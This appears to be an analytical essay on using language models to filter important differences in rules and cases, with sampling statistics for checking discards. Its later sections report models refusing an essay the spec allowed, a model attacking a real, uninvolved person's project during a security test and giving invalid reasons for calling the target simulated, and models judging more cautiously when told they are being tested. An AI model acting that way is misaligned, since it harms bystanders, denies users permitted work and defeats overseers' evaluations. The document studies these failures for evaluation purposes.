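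Concrete cases also helped in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026), which measures a rule's ambiguity by how much raters disagree when they apply it. If p is the average judgement, from 0 to 1, that the rule permits a case, the case scores 4p(1 − p). An even split scores 1, a split of 27 to 3 scores 0.36, and a unanimous verdict scores 0. A language model can invent the cases and simulate the raters. For 20 policies on campus speech, the rank correlation between simulated and human scores was 0.48. Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was gave a much weaker correlation. On policies designed to sound clearer or vaguer than they were, the direct ratings came out nearly in reverse order.

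### When models agree and are wrong

Selecting only cases where models disagree discards the cases where they agree, even if those deserve attention. Zhang and colleagues found that all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The refusal may be right, but under the Model Spec, models were supposed to present perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion, and to help in a similar example about a tobacco company. The people who wrote the rules need to resolve this conflict, which a search for disagreement would have missed. Xie and colleagues give this as a reason to check the text of the rules directly.

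Scenarios in which all five models fail the check are rare among those where the models agree, but there may be many scenarios where they agree. The failure rate is 0.7% in the low-disagreement group and 9.7% in the high-disagreement group, so the two groups contain about the same number of these failures if the low-disagreement group is 14 times as large.

Using more models helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, as did more accurate models, even after accounting for company. Using more accurate models may therefore reduce the number of mistakes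 but make the remaining ones more likely to be shared.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong. On one of those questions, all 37 gave the same wrong answer.

How a filter combines the models' judgements also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A filter should therefore keep a difference if any model rates it as important. This would give people more to read, but it could keep important differences that most models miss.

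Suppose three language models each wrongly discard 10% of the important differences. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of the important differences are discarded by all three. If they have exactly the same blind spot, all three discard the same 10%, and nothing in their answers reveals the problem. An answer key would expose the shared mistake, but there isn't one for what people care about.

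### Whose relevance, and which words

A model's judgments about which differences matter may also match some people's better than others'. Zhang and colleagues found that, when values conflicted, responses from Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, those from Gemini models emotional depth, and those from OpenAI models efficiency. A developer who chooses one company's model as the filter may therefore be choosing which values count, perhaps without realizing it.

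Simulating a range of people is a partial remedy. Dong and colleagues had a language model invent raters in opposing pairs, such as a university administrator and a student activist. But the model chose which identities to include and what each would think. The simulated ratings had a correlation of only 0.48 with those of real people, so they could often be wrong. The human raters were American adults balanced by political party, so the study doesn't show how well the method would represent people elsewhere. The researchers also warn that simulated raters could give the false impression that the public had been consulted.

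Other differences may never reach the filter because nobody has put them into words. The 3,307 values in the stress test came from what Claude models had expressed, so the scenarios could not include a value the models never expressed. Similarly, Dong and colleagues note that their method may miss ambiguities that appear only in cases no policy author would have anticipated.

New technology is likely to create such cases. For example, a language model trained only on writing from before modern medicine might not have flagged whether death depends on the heart or the brain as a question to put to people. Today's training data covers heart transplants, but today's models presumably miss other distinctions that people have not yet needed to draw.

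### Stating that something matters and acting on it

A model may correctly state that a difference matters and still not act accordingly. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project run by a real person who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation at the UK AI Security Institute, giving the model increasing amounts of evidence that the target was real and uninvolved. As the evidence increased, the model more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it kept attacking just as often, even with all 16 pieces of evidence. Six of the seven models they compared frequently attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm real people, though for some of them the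 gap between answers and actions depended on how the researchers worded the question.

Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the target was simulated. The model could therefore recognize in principle that it matters whether a person is real or simulated, and still choose whichever answer let it continue with its task.

A language model can still be useful as a filter, because a filter only has to list the differences that deserve attention. But a developer can't treat that list as evidence that the behaviour of the same model, or of another trained in the same way, will reflect those differences. Establishing that requires separate behavioural tests.

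The statements can also change with the setting. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) asked 20 models to judge whether to start a war, with and without a cue that this was an alignment test. The cue lowered the average willingness score from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's score fell. A model used as a filter may be less careful in ordinary use than in a test, so developers should check it on its everyday work.

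### Checking what the filter discards

The most direct check is for people to examine a random sample of the differences the model discarded and count how many it should have kept. Suppose the model discards 99,000 of 100,000 candidate differences and sends the rest to people. If a fraction p of the discards matter, the chance of finding none that matter in a random sample of n is (1 − p)^n. With n = 300, this chance is 5% when p is about 1%. So if people check 300 discards and find none that matter, they can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the discards matter.

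| Discards checked | Important ones found | Upper limit on the share that matter (95% confidence) | Upper limit on the number among 99,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | about 980 |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% | about 2,500 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | about 99 |

The filter should be judged by the share of important differences it loses, which can be large even when its error rate is only 1%. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 differences sent to people turn out to be important. If people then check a random sample of 300 discarded differences and find none that are important, that result is still compatible with the filter having discarded as many as 980 of 1,180 important differences, or 83%. Finding none in a sample of 3,000 lowers that limit to 99 of 299, or 33%. Ruling out a large loss can therefore take people more time than reading everything the filter kept.

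A small sample of the discards can also miss important differences by chance. Suppose 0.7% of the discards were important, the same rate at which all five OpenAI models failed in the low-disagreement scenarios. A sample of 300 would then contain two important differences on average, but 12% of such samples would contain none.

People can use their time better by sampling some kinds of discard more heavily. If 1,000 of the 99,000 discards concern doses of medicine, a random sample of 300 would include only about three of them, so they merit a separate, larger sample. Sampling only the discards on which models disagreed would miss the mistakes they all made.

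The reviewers make mistakes too. If they recognize only 80% of the important differences they see, the 1% limit in the table becomes 1.25%. They will probably miss more if they read only the model's descriptions, so they should see the original cases.

Developers can also plant differences they already know are important and count how many the filter discards. If it discards 6 out of 50, it loses about 12% of differences of that kind, the same rate at which the masks in *Masked IRL* lost relevant numbers after clarification. This test estimates the share lost without a search through thousands of discards, but only for the kinds of difference that developers thought to plant.

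Neither check can detect an important difference that was never on the model's list. To find one, developers need a second list from a source that doesn't depend on the language model's vocabulary, such as classifiers trained to disagree on unlabelled data. If people find an important difference on the second list that is missing from the model's, the problem is how the candidates were described, and a better ranking would not have helped.
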